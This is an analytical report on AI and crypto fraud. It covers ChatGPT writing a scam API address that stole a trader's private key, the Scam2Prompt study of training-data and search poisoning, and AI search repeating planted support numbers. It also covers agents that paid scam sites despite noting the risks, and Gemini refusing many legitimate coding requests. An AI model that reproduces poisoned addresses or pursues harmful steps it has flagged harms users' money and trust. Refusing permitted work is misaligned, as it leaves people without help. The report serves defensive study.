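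Many of the sites used ready-made tools, even for translation. About 43% included a language-translation script, compared with 5% of the world's 10,000 most popular sites, and 35% used a standard tool for showing live market charts. A fraudster can therefore set up a trading site in Portuguese without using a generative model to write anything.

Netcraft has removed more than 1.36 million cryptocurrency investment scam sites since March 2020, but only 72,535 of those in the year to October 2025, compared with an average of roughly 280,000 a year before that. If AI had caused a large increase in new sites, takedown companies should be removing more of them. Liang describes a "sustained surge", which is hard to reconcile with these totals. The fall doesn't prove that there are fewer scams, because better screening may be hiding more sites and Netcraft may have changed what it looks for or how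 it counts, but Netcraft's figures provide no evidence of an AI-driven increase.

The number of sites is also a poor measure of how much victims lose. Muzammil and colleagues traced $2.04 million in bitcoin and Ethereum payments to wallet addresses from 2,923 sites, an average of about $700 per site. The real total is probably higher, because they could not see payments in other currencies or to addresses the sites revealed only to some victims. Still, A.H. in the Ohio case lost about 950 times that average through one fake platform.

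AI could have a larger effect on how long sites last, if varying the text and code of each copy helps it escape detection. If sites lasted twice as long on average, a gang buying domains at the same rate would have twice as many live at once. No measurement shows that AI has made sites last longer. Fraudsters also have little reason to vary their investment sites while blocklists miss nearly all of them, and in 2024 many fraudsters were still using the same phone number across multiple pages.

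## Scam addresses in code written by AI models

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 after he asked ChatGPT for a trading program and it wrote a scam service's address into the code. No fraudster had mentioned the service to him. Fraudsters usually bring victims to their sites with text messages, advertisements or weeks of chat, but these had published instructions for programmers and relied on search engines and AI to spread them.

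### The Solana script

The trader, who goes by r_ocky.eth, wanted to buy tokens automatically on Pump.fun, a popular trading platform on the Solana blockchain. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat log he published. ChatGPT first wrote a script for Ethereum, a different blockchain. When he corrected it, ChatGPT wrote a general Solana script that used a genuine software library. He then said the script had to buy from Pump.fun, and the next version sent its orders through an outside service called SolanaApis.

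SolanaApis posed as an API, a web address that other programs contact to get data or carry out a task. Pump.fun had no official trading API, so programmers who wanted one had to use another company's. Genuine providers' APIs took more work to set up. SolanaApis needed only one simple request, which had to contain the user's private key.

No honest service needs that key, because with a genuine API the user's own computer signs each transaction with the key and sends only the signature. heise online's *ChatGPT* points out that the key's destination was plainly visible in the script, just below a comment describing the data it would send. r_ocky.eth, who said he had been in a hurry, missed this and used his main wallet instead of one set up for testing. The script failed at first, so he debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds. The thieves emptied his wallet within 30 minutes of the successful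 run.

The victim traced the money to an address he believed was the thieves' main wallet. Azuma (2024) reports in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* that the address had received more than $100,000 in apparently stolen funds. At $2,500 per victim, that would be about 40 people, but nobody has shown that all the money came through SolanaApis or that the other victims found it through AI. Even $100,000 is tiny compared with the billions that Americans lose to fake cryptocurrency investments each year.

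### Search results or training data

Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, called the case "AI poisoning", meaning that fraudsters had planted text in the model's training data. Chen and colleagues also use the case to introduce a study of training data. The dates count against this explanation. The SolanaApis domain was only two months old at the time of the theft, according to CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*. But the training data of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, stopped at November 2023 until an update in January 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), so the model could hardly have learned the address of a domain that did not yet exist.

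An editor at CryptoSlate noticed a "sources" section in the victim's screenshot, which suggests that ChatGPT had searched the web. It probably found SolanaApis that way and failed to recognise it as a scam.

The fraudsters posted documentation for their API on GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, sites that programmers trust and where search engines could find it. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes blog tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories (public folders of code). Several fake accounts, with biographies, profile pictures and a believable history of programming, shared the same trading bot with the scam API hidden inside it. The documentation described a way to buy tokens on Pump.fun through Solana, which is almost exactly what r_ocky.eth had asked for. Because there was no official API, the scam was the best match.

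GitHub quickly removed a repository that he reported. Chen and colleagues found the operation still running in August 2025, on a slightly different domain.

Netcraft believes the fraudsters designed the accounts so that AI companies would collect them as training data. The accounts would also attract human programmers, so their purpose is hard to establish, but text like this can end up in training data whether or not anyone intended it to. AI companies train models to predict the next piece of text, using trillions of words of text, much of it copied from the public web. If many pages describe buying Solana tokens and give the same address, a model trained on them becomes likely to produce that address when a user asks for a program that buys Solana tokens. The model may learn the address without learning that a thief owns it. Taking the site down afterwards does not change the model, which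 can keep producing the address until its developer corrects or replaces the model.

Victims can spread the address further. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of having been written with AI coding tools. An AI company that filters its training data by account reputation might reject the fraudsters' fake profiles but accept these projects, because real programmers own them.

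### How Scam2Prompt works

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how often models produce scam addresses without searching the web, so their main experiment probably doesn't cover the case that opens their paper.

The researchers began with two public blocklists, one from the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask with 187,555 entries and one from the security company PhishFort with 119,828. Most of the sites were offline or had no readable text, which left 28,570 pages. They reduced each page to the text a visitor would see. Three models then generated a total of 265,114 coding requests based on these pages.

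Next, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program for nearly every request, producing just over a million programs in total. The researchers extracted the web addresses from the code and checked them with ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. They counted an address as malicious if any of the three services flagged it.

On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the programs. Making the models' answers more random barely changed the result. In a repeat with four of the pairings, the rates were between 4.19% and 5.09%.

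Three of the researchers also read requests to check that an ordinary programmer might make them. They read only the candidates for a smaller, harder set, so nobody screened most of the 265,114 requests behind the 4.24% figure.

### What the 4.24% measures

Every request behind this figure was based on a page on a blocklist. The researchers told the models that wrote the requests to use details specific to that page, so that a model answering them would be likely to draw on it. The risk is far lower for an ordinary coding request, such as one for a program to sort a spreadsheet.

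If one in 1,000 real coding requests resembled those in the experiment, about one program in 24,000 would contain a scam address. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented. To be harmed, the user would still have to run the program and give it something worth stealing.

Researchers at Unit 42 put 685,339 questions based on 913 genuine brands to two small models released in 2025. The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, and security systems flagged 0.61% of them as malicious. In Scam2Prompt's worst pairing, 17.6% of the addresses were malicious, nearly 30 times the share in Unit 42's test. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two tests used different models and checkers, and Unit 42 chose questions that tend to make models invent things. Still, it suggests that most of the failures in Scam2Prompt depend on asking about the kinds of services that scammers offer.

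Errors by the checkers could also raise the rate. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 sets of test requests, including this one. None came with a Fleiss' kappa or similar measure of how far independent judges agree on the results. Random errors would matter little. In the repeat runs the models wrote about 0.4 addresses per program, so if the checkers wrongly flagged 1% of harmless addresses, that would account for less than a tenth of the 4.24%.

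A systematic error could matter more. Chen and colleagues describe the three checkers as independent, but their examples show ChainPatrol relying on MetaMask's blocklist, one of the two lists the study started from. If that list includes an honest company by mistake, one model writes requests about the company's service, another correctly gives the company's address, and ChainPatrol counts the answer as a scam.

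### Remembered addresses and guessed ones

Chen and colleagues attribute the results to scam pages in the training data. The same 2,029 malicious domains appeared in the output of all four models, which the researchers see as a sign that the models' developers collected the same parts of the public web.

Some of the agreement arose because the models answered the same requests, many of which contained the address. All four models wrote a malicious address in response to 3,150 requests, and 1,991 of those requests (63%) contained a known scam address.

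A model can also guess an address from a name. One request in the study asked for a program to use YoMix, a service that mixes bitcoins to hide where they came from. The request included the name's ".IO" ending, which made it a complete domain name, so a model only had to add a standard prefix or ending to produce a plausible API address. All four models gave an address on a blocklisted domain, although the scam page behind the request was on a different domain. Grok Code Fast 1, which Chen and colleagues tested later, wrote in a code comment that the address was "assumed" and that the user should verify it.

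If a thief controls the domain, the user faces the same risk whether the model reproduced the address from its training data or made it up. The distinction matters to the model's developer because removing scam pages from the training data would not stop the model from making up addresses.

The better evidence for contamination comes from requests that named no scam address. The programs written in response contained 1,853 malicious domains, of which 1,105 were on neither of the two starting blocklists. A request can still name a service without giving its address, so the models may have guessed some of these domains too. Training data probably explains part of the effect, but the experiment can't show how much.

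### The 1,377 hardest requests

To test newer models, Chen and colleagues built a harder set from the 3,150 requests on which all four models had failed, about 1.2% of the total. They took all 1,159 that named no scam address and a random 400 of those that did. After they removed requests that did not call for a program, 1,377 remained, of which 342 named a scam address and 1,035 did not. About half concerned cryptocurrency and related services, and the rest covered subjects such as online shops and general finance.

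The table shows results for seven models released in 2025. The first three columns give the share of requests that produced a program with a malicious address. The last column gives this share for the 637 requests that all seven models completed.

| Model | All 1,377 | Scam address named (342) | No scam address named (1,035) | Refused | Completed by all (637) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 10.2% | 13.8% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
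| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 26.3% | 20.6% | 1.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 29.8% | 35.7% | 8.4% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 42.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 42.1% | 45.2% | 0.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 42.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% | 49.1% |

These rates represent everyday risk even less well than the 4.24% does, because the researchers kept only requests on which four earlier models had failed. They call the set a stress test and warn against treating the results as the risk from a natural request.

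The 1,035 requests without a scam address matter more because the model has to supply the address, and the user has no reason to suspect it. When the user provides a scam address, the model is arguably just following instructions. Six of the seven models did slightly worse on the requests without a scam address, while GPT-5 did better.

The older models had failed on all 1,377 requests by definition, so comparing the newer models with them can exaggerate the improvement. When the researchers ran the set through GPT-4o again in November 2025, two months after the main experiment, it failed on only 50.04%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Chance may also have played a part. Hosted models can give different answers to the same request even on settings meant to prevent this, and a set chosen for its failures will include some requests that a model would get right on another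 try. The four worst models of 2025 failed on 43% to 47% of the requests, hardly an improvement on GPT-4o's 50%.

The smallest of three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 was the safest, failing on 34.9% of the requests, compared with about 41% for the two larger ones. It probably did better because it wrote shorter programs, fewer of which contained any address. Asking GPT-4o to break the task into steps, or showing it examples of good answers first, made no difference.

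### How refusals change the ranking

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest rate mainly because it refused 553 of the requests. A refusal can't contain a scam address, but it also means that someone with a legitimate project gets no program.

Chen and colleagues compared the models in pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the requests where one model failed and the other did not. With refusals counted as safe, GPT-5 failed on 216 of the 307 such requests for that pair and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on the other 91, a gap far too large to be chance. Among the 637 requests that every model completed, GPT-5 failed on 80 where Gemini did not, and Gemini failed on 59 where GPT-5 did not. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence that Gemini chooses addresses more safely than GPT-5 is weak. Both models were clearly better than the other five.

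Gemini also seems to have refused the wrong requests. Each of the other models had a slightly higher failure rate on the 637 shared requests than on all the requests it had completed. If Gemini had refused the most dangerous requests, the rate on the shared requests should have been lower. Gemini may have refused requests because of subjects such as cryptocurrency mixing rather than the risk of a scam address, but the researchers did not test this.

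GPT-5's rate also makes the model look somewhat better than it should, because in 126 cases it neither refused nor finished a program. In most of these cases, it wrote prose instead of code.

### Filters and web search

Chen and colleagues ran three general safety filters over the roughly 3,450 malicious programs the seven models wrote. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, running the safety model Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, caught eight, even though the researchers had added a category for scam addresses to its instructions. OpenAI's Moderation API caught none. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 291, or 8.4%. The researchers did not run the filters on harmless programs, so it is unclear how often Llama Guard would raise false alarms.

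These filters classify text by its meaning, and a program that contacts a thief's server can look exactly like one that contacts a bank's. The filters also passed nearly all of the requests, which was correct because the requests were harmless.

Web search helped more. The researchers let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check the addresses in its code and to reply with only a warning if any were unsafe. The share of requests that produced a malicious address fell from 50.04% to 29.41%, or from 689 requests to 405. GPT-4o gave the warning in response to 208 requests. It did so for 24% of the requests that named a scam address and 12% of the others.

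Search and the safety instruction were added together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. When GPT-4o still failed, it often found nothing about the address and used it anyway, or found pages that did not clearly identify it as a scam. Search can also introduce scam addresses, as it probably did for r_ocky.eth. The fall to 29.41% is the net effect for these requests, and the fall could be smaller for a service that fraudsters have promoted heavily.

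A model that finds no useful search results has to judge by the address itself, which models do badly. *MalURLBench* (2026) tested 12 models with 61,845 disguised malicious addresses and found that the models often accepted them.

### Checking addresses before the user sees the code

Chen and colleagues recommend using separate software to check each program after the model finishes it. The software extracts every web address and looks each one up in databases of known scams, so the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the software finds a match, it can withhold the code or have the model write a version without that address. The researchers knew of no commercial model that did this when they wrote the paper.

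Such a check would score perfectly on the researchers' own test, because the test counts an address as malicious only if one of the three checkers already flags it. The score would not measure how well the check catches unlisted scams, some of which the researchers found. They reported active domains missing from MetaMask's blocklist, and MetaMask confirmed and added 62 of them.

The gap may be much larger for fake investment sites, since MetaMask's blocklist lacked nearly all of the ones Muzammil and colleagues looked up. Combining several databases helps, because at least one of the three checkers flagged each of the 1,105 malicious domains that were on neither starting blocklist.

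New scam domains are harder to catch because, as Unit 42 explains, blocklists depend on earlier reports and reputation scores take time to build up. SolanaApis was about two months old when it took r_ocky.eth's key. A warning about any domain less than six months old would have flagged it, along with every legitimate new service.

In his case, the scam was detectable from the code. No legitimate service asks for a private key, so software could block any program that sends one to an outside address, whether or not the address is on a list. This would have saved his money, but it would not stop a scam API that takes a payment or collects a password, since legitimate services do both.

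Developers could also remove scam pages from the training data, or adjust a trained model to weaken the link between a task and a scam address. Chen and colleagues suggest both methods but did not test them. Removing pages, like checking addresses against a list, works only for scams the developer already knows about. But developers can update a list every day without retraining the model.

### After the 2025 models

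The tested models are now old. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October it was bringing GPT-6.1 Terra to its coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). Nobody appears to have published results for the 1,377 requests on the leading models of late 2026. The newer models should be better at recognising a suspicious service, and many search the web. They may therefore repeat fewer addresses from their training data and depend more on search results.

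Rerunning the old requests would be useful but could make models look safer than they are. The requests are public, so developers may have trained their models on them, and many of the scam domains have probably closed. Scam2Prompt is designed to turn newly discovered scam sites into new requests, which would avoid both problems.

r_ocky.eth had to copy and run his script himself, and he had several chances to notice the private key. Coding agents, a newer kind of tool that the experiment does not cover, can download and run software without showing the user each step. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes tests on several commercial tools in which agents fetched and ran code from repositories whose names models had invented. With an agent, the address check has to happen before the program runs, because the user may never read the code.

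## Scam addresses in chatbot and AI search answers

People who don't write code also ask chatbots for an exchange's login page, a wallet to download or a customer support number, and a wrong answer can lead them to a scammer.

Chatbots and AI search tools can give users a scam address in two ways. A model that answers without searching the web may generate a wrong or nonexistent address, as some models did when they wrote code. If nobody owns that address, a thief can register it and wait for visitors. An AI search tool, which looks up web pages and summarises them, may instead find a page that fraudsters planted and repeat the address or phone number on it.

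Some wrong answers are much worse than others. An address that belongs to an unrelated business wastes the user's time. An unregistered address leads nowhere, though a fraudster could register it later. The AI has sent the user to a scam only if a fraudster already controls the site or phone number.

### Netcraft's test of login addresses

In July 2025 Netcraft published a test of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models. Its researchers asked the models, in everyday language, where to log in to 50 brands in industries such as finance, retail, technology and utilities. In one question the user had lost a bookmark, and in another the user wanted to be sure of reaching the official site. Netcraft did not publish the list of brands.

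Over several rounds the models gave 131 site names on 97 domains.

| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or an owner who had put nothing on it | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated, legitimate business | 5 | 5% |
| A fraudster | 0 | 0% |

Netcraft's 34% is the share of different domains that the brands didn't own, not the share of answers that gave one, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at such a site. If a model gave the right address 99 times and a wrong one once, half of its domains would be wrong but only 1% of its answers. The 28 empty domains include parked ones, which someone already owns, so fewer than 28 may have been open to registration.

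Credit unions and regional banks did worse than global companies, probably because the training data contains less text about them. A small wallet company might have the same problem, but Netcraft gives no results for cryptocurrency brands.

### Registering the names that models invent

Unit 42 looked for thieves who register domain names that AI models invent. Its two small models produced 2.1 million addresses, 37% of which didn't work. Unit 42 estimates that these failed addresses contained about 250,000 domains open to registration, but its own breakdown implies far fewer. In 89% of the failures, the model had added a non-existent page or subdomain to a real domain, and an outsider can't register either. The remaining failures total about 87,630 addresses, so they contain at most that many domains open to registration.

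Unit 42 describes six cases in which criminals used a domain that the models had also invented. Two of the sites imitated postal services, two imitated betting companies and two imitated banks. In five cases, the criminals registered the domain 23 to 51 days after the models had produced it. One of these domains, which imitated a postal service's online marketplace, hosted a phishing kit that its maker had built with an AI coding assistant.

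The timing does not show that the criminals got the names from a model, because a brand name followed by "login" or "business" is an obvious choice for anyone running a phishing site. In the sixth case, a thief had registered a name resembling a United Arab Emirates bank's 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. Unit 42 also reports no victim who reached any of the six sites through an AI answer.

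### What AI search tools return

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, tested seven AI search products, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Copilot. They built queries from the addresses of 100 malicious sites, mostly collected in late 2024, or from keywords describing the sites. They rated 47% of the responses as risky, and 34% cited harmful content directly. As with the coding requests in Scam2Prompt, these rates apply to people already looking for what a scam site offers. Responses to questions in ordinary sentences were less risky than responses to lists of keywords.

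Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a later test that is a better guide to everyday risk. In June 2026, the company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retailers. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of the 2,905 responses (about 49) and made up 0.28% of the 20,706 links (about 58). They led to live sites that attackers controlled, so they count as relayed frauds. Perplexity returned the most, though Netcraft does not give a rate for each product.

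The first link in one Copilot answer went to a fake Wells Fargo login page. Another AI search answer recommended a fake shop in response to a request for the official site of Kohl's, an American department store. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver has also found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers.

Netcraft's results of 34% and 1.7% can't be compared to show improvement, because the two tests measured different things. The first tested models without web search and found no live scams among the 97 domains, while the second tested search products and counted only malicious links. Netcraft sees a shift from invented addresses to planted ones, which is plausible now that the products search the web. It did not put the same questions to an ordinary search engine, so its figures can't show whether AI search is more dangerous than ordinary search.

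Netcraft's 2026 test did not cover wallets or exchanges either, but fraudsters have prepared pages for their users. In 2025 Netcraft reported more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages on GitBook, a service for publishing software documentation. Many posed as product manuals or support pages for cryptocurrency users. Netcraft believes fraudsters wrote them for chatbots to pick up, but it gives no example of a chatbot repeating one. They could also attract people through ordinary search.

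### Fake support numbers

A phone number is harder to judge than a web address because it doesn't contain the company's name. Fraudsters post their own numbers beside well-known brand names on obscure websites, and AI search tools repeat them without checking them, according to Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026). Gizmodo reports that the security company Aurascape found such numbers in answers from Perplexity and AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results.

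Three Israeli researchers have found planted phone numbers for 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Thousands of new posts appear each day, many on government and university websites, and archived copies remain available after a site deletes the original. The figure of 374 counts the brands these posts target, not the wrong answers users receive. The call centres also offer to do what callers ask, such as changing a flight, but charge far more than the official price.

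Google told the researchers that its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws did not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed their report because it could not reproduce the answers. Chatbot answers vary, so one failed attempt to reproduce a fake number is weak evidence of how often other users receive it.

Chatbots and AI search tools often give wrong phone numbers even when no fraud is involved. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports a test by the marketing agency Seer Interactive in which Perplexity and Google's AI Mode supplied a number 99% of the time and ChatGPT 97%. The agency did not show that the wrong numbers belonged to scammers, but a product that almost always supplies a number will also supply one when the only number it can find is false.

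A chatbot can also tell users that a scam phone number they found elsewhere is genuine. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) discussed a case on his blog in which a man found a suspicious number through Google and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was a Facebook helpline. The chatbot wrongly said it was, and the man was scammed.

The best-documented loss is that of Alex Rivlin, a business owner who wanted to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise. Android Authority reports that he called a number from an AI Overview and gave his card details, and that unauthorised charges followed. The account comes from his own Facebook post. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* gives a second-hand account of a customer of the Indian delivery company Swiggy who called a number from an AI Overview. The supposed agent asked the customer to share a screen and accept a payment request,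 but the article does not establish that the customer lost money. Couch-Friedman (2026) reports in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* that fake call centres have cheated travellers out of thousands of dollars.

These reports include one named victim's account of a loss, further losses among travellers, and no confirmed loss by a wallet or exchange user. The closest cryptocurrency case is the $2,500 that r_ocky.eth lost through code from ChatGPT. Total losses are probably higher, since victims may not remember whether a phone number came from an AI summary or from the links below it.

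### From a question to an empty account

There is no documented case of an exchange customer losing money because of an AI answer, but the separate steps have all happened. The law firm Silver Miller warns that fake Coinbase support numbers have appeared in online complaint listings, which then show up in ordinary search results. Fortune (2024) reported that a Coinbase user lost $100,000 in 20 minutes after calling what he thought was customer support. He had apparently found the number through a Google advertisement.

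The example below replaces the advertisement with an AI answer.

| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| A fraudster posts a false support number in a complaint listing | The website removes phone numbers from complaints |
| A customer who can't log in asks an AI search tool for the exchange's number, and the tool repeats the false one | The tool gives a number only if it finds it on the exchange's own site |
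| The customer calls | The customer looks for the number in the exchange's app first |
| The fake agent asks for a login code or a shared screen | The customer hangs up |
| The fraudster sends $100,000 from the account to another wallet address | The exchange delays large transfers to new addresses |

The second check would protect the most people because it doesn't rely on a worried customer to notice a problem. It would also prevent the tool from giving a number when the company publishes none. The products in Seer's test rarely withheld a number in that situation.

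Coinbase told Fortune that its support staff would never contact customers first by phone or social media, but that usual warning is less useful in this example because the customer makes the call. The theft took 20 minutes, so a one-hour delay on the transfer could have given the customer time to stop it, provided they realised in time and could reach the real company. People who hold their own private keys have no exchange to delay the payment, so their last chance to prevent the theft is to refuse the fake agent's request.

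### AI agents on scam sites

Some AI agents can open a site, fill in its forms and pay, which removes the user's chance to notice a false address. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 363 scam websites rebuilt from reported cases, giving them ordinary tasks such as booking a rental or putting money into an investment plan. The agents ran on six models and used simulated money and personal data. The share of cases in which they took the harmful final step ranged from 11% with GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On 53 legitimate sites built in the same way, they completed at least 94% of the tasks.

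The agents were much better at protecting secrets than at protecting money. The table shows how often they took the harmful step in the types of fraud most similar to those cryptocurrency users face.

| Type of fraud | Average of six models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investments | 34% | 11% | 58% |
| Fees to release a withdrawal | 21% | 8% | 38% |
| Phishing for login details | 7% | 4% | 10% |
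| Wallet drainers and similar permission requests | 7% | 4% | 17% |

When the user's instructions included a password or a wallet's recovery phrase, the agents never submitted it. This offers little protection against a fake trading platform, where the scam works if the agent just makes a payment.

In 220 of the 492 successful scams, the agent mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that a site wanted 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, then paid the fee. When Wu and colleagues asked the models directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those on which they had earlier taken the harmful step.

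The researchers added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some sites might be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. They tried this with three of the models, which had taken the harmful step in about a quarter of cases. That rate fell by 24 percentage points, to almost zero, while the task completion rate on legitimate sites fell by three points. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

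Real scam sites could be harder to recognise than those in the test, because Wu and colleagues made sure that a sign of the fraud appeared before the final step, and had to add it themselves on about half of the sites. They did not test human users for comparison, and most of the six models were cheap, fast versions rather than their makers' strongest.

The experiment started each agent on the scam site, so it does not measure how often an agent would get there. For login pages, Netcraft's 2026 figures allow a rough estimate. An agent that picked a link at random from those AI search answers would land on a malicious site 0.28% of the time. If it then gave away login details in 7% of those cases, about two login tasks in 10,000 would end in theft. The risk would be higher if agents favour the first link and that link is fake, as it was in the Copilot answer. For fake investment platforms,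 the 7% would become 34%, but nobody has measured how often AI search leads to one.

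## What blockchain payments show about operations that buy AI tools

Blockchain records could help show whether AI makes scammers richer, because they record what an operation takes from its victims and some of what it spends. Interviews and banned accounts show only how scammers use AI. Chainalysis compared scams that had paid sellers of AI tools with scams that had no visible payments to them, and found that the first group earned 4.5 times as much. TRM Labs counts scam reports that mention AI and rates criminals' use of AI on a scale from 0 to 100. Both companies sell tracing services to police forces and exchanges, so they have a commercial interest in making the threat look large, but few others have comparable data.

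### From one payment to a whole operation

Investigators start with an address they already connect to a crime, often because a victim paid it. They then look for other addresses controlled by the same person or group. With bitcoin, the best clue is co-spending, where a single transaction draws on several addresses. The transaction needs the private key for each address, so one person or group probably holds all the keys. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) treats co-spending into a shared wallet as a sign that one Russia-linked exchange was a rebranded version of another.

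Fraudsters mostly collect USDT. A USDT transfer on networks such as Ethereum or Tron usually draws on one address, so co-spending is less useful. Investigators instead look for patterns, such as many addresses forwarding money to the same collecting address or cashing out at the same place. These clues are weaker because two unrelated gangs can hire the same launderer.

According to Koven, Chainalysis traced a cryptocurrency ransom paid by a captive in the KK Park compound to a central wallet that also held hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds. This ties the money to the compound, but a compound can house several companies, and a wallet of that size may serve many of them. The average revenue per operation therefore depends heavily on whether the wallet is counted as one operation or twenty.

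Investigators also have to decide whether an address belongs to a scam. TRM separates addresses it has verified as fraudulent from those the public reports to Chainabuse, a complaints site it runs. About a third of the money in TRM's fraud total for 2025 went to addresses it counted on the basis of these reports.

Many sellers of AI tools advertise on Telegram and take cryptocurrency. To spot a purchase, a tracing company needs the seller's address, which it can check for payments from addresses it has labelled as scams. *Testimony of Ari Redbord* (2025) describes a romance-baiting operation that sent victims' money directly to platforms selling AI video tools, and calls this strong evidence that organised scam networks pay for deepfakes. TRM Labs' *AI-enabled Fraud* concludes from similar payments only that the scammers were "likely" using the services. The cautious wording is better because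 a payment shows an amount and a date, but not what the buyer received or whether anyone used it.

Most AI use probably leaves no trace on a blockchain. Workers in KK Park used the free version of ChatGPT, and a gang can pay for a subscription with a bank card. If a gang moves its money to an exchange and pays the seller from there, the ledger shows a payment from the exchange's pooled funds. If it buys through a guarantee marketplace, the money may go to the marketplace's escrow wallet first.

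### What the labels leave out

Tracing companies can count only the addresses they have found, so their totals for past years rise as they find more. TRM first put all criminal cryptocurrency income for 2023 at $34.8 billion and later raised this to over $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. By January 2026 its figure for 2023 was $73.3 billion, more than twice the original. Chainalysis also raised its total for 2023, from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*.

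TRM does not count crimes in which the victim pays in ordinary currency and the thieves later convert it to cryptocurrency, because the blockchain alone rarely shows where such money came from. Thomson Reuters explains that tracing companies count what they can prove on the blockchain, whereas the FBI counts what victims report. Transparency International U.S. (2026) advises readers to treat the companies' totals as "directional rather than definitive".

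Missing addresses make an operation's total too low, and they can also distort comparisons between operations that buy AI and those that don't. For example, a gang might have 20 addresses that each received $50,000, one of which also paid a face-swapping vendor. A company that has found all 20 would see a $1 million operation with a link to AI, while a company that has found just one would see a $50,000 operation and have a one in 20 chance of seeing the link. Operations that investigators have mapped thoroughly will therefore look both richer and more likely to buy AI, even if the AI earned them nothing.

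### The Chainalysis comparison

Koven presented Chainalysis's results to the Senate Committee on Aging in January 2026. The company divided scams into those with and without a visible payment to Chinese AI vendors. These vendors, often based on Telegram, sell face-swapping software, other deepfake tools and language models.

| Measure | With a link to an AI vendor | Without a link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
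| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Chainalysis also sorted the scams by how much money and how many transfers they received per day. Of those with a link, 76% were high on both measures. Koven does not say where the company drew the line between high and low. If it used the medians for all scams, at most half of all scams could be high on both, so 76% would be well above the overall share.

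The gap is too large to dismiss as noise unless the group of buyers is very small, and Koven gives no group sizes. Scam incomes are also uneven. A few giant frauds can raise an average a great deal but hardly affect the median, or middle value. A scam without a link that took the median $518 a day would need almost four years to reach its group's average of $719,000, and few scams last that long. Some very large operations with no visible AI purchase are probably pulling that average up, which means a gang can become very rich without one.

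Chainalysis had made a much stronger claim in May 2025, when it reported that 60% of the money sent to known scam wallets went to scammers who used AI, up from a little over 20% in 2024, according to Jakobson in The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site. If AI-linked scams earn 4.5 times as much as the others, they would have to make up a quarter of all scams to take 60% of the money. The earlier figure probably used a broader definition, since Jakobson's list of AI tactics includes fake trading platforms and impersonation, which both long predate generative AI.

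Broad definitions of AI scams can attribute large sums to small uses of AI. MetaMax, a pyramid scheme, received close to $200 million and appears to have had an AI-generated chief executive, according to TRM Labs. Counting it as an AI scam would add that entire sum to the total, although the scheme would surely have attracted many of the same victims with a hired actor.

### Who buys the tools

Koven argues that the extra transfers indicate AI lets scammers reach and manage more victims at once, and that the extra money suggests AI makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the gap without that caution, as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared separate operations, which may have differed before any of them bought AI.

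Size is the most likely difference. According to TRM, one face-swapping vendor charged about $3,000 for a year's package. That is less than a day's revenue for the median operation with a link and almost six days' revenue for the median operation without one. Large operations probably buy more of everything. They also have more victims who ask for video calls, and they may employ someone to find new tools.

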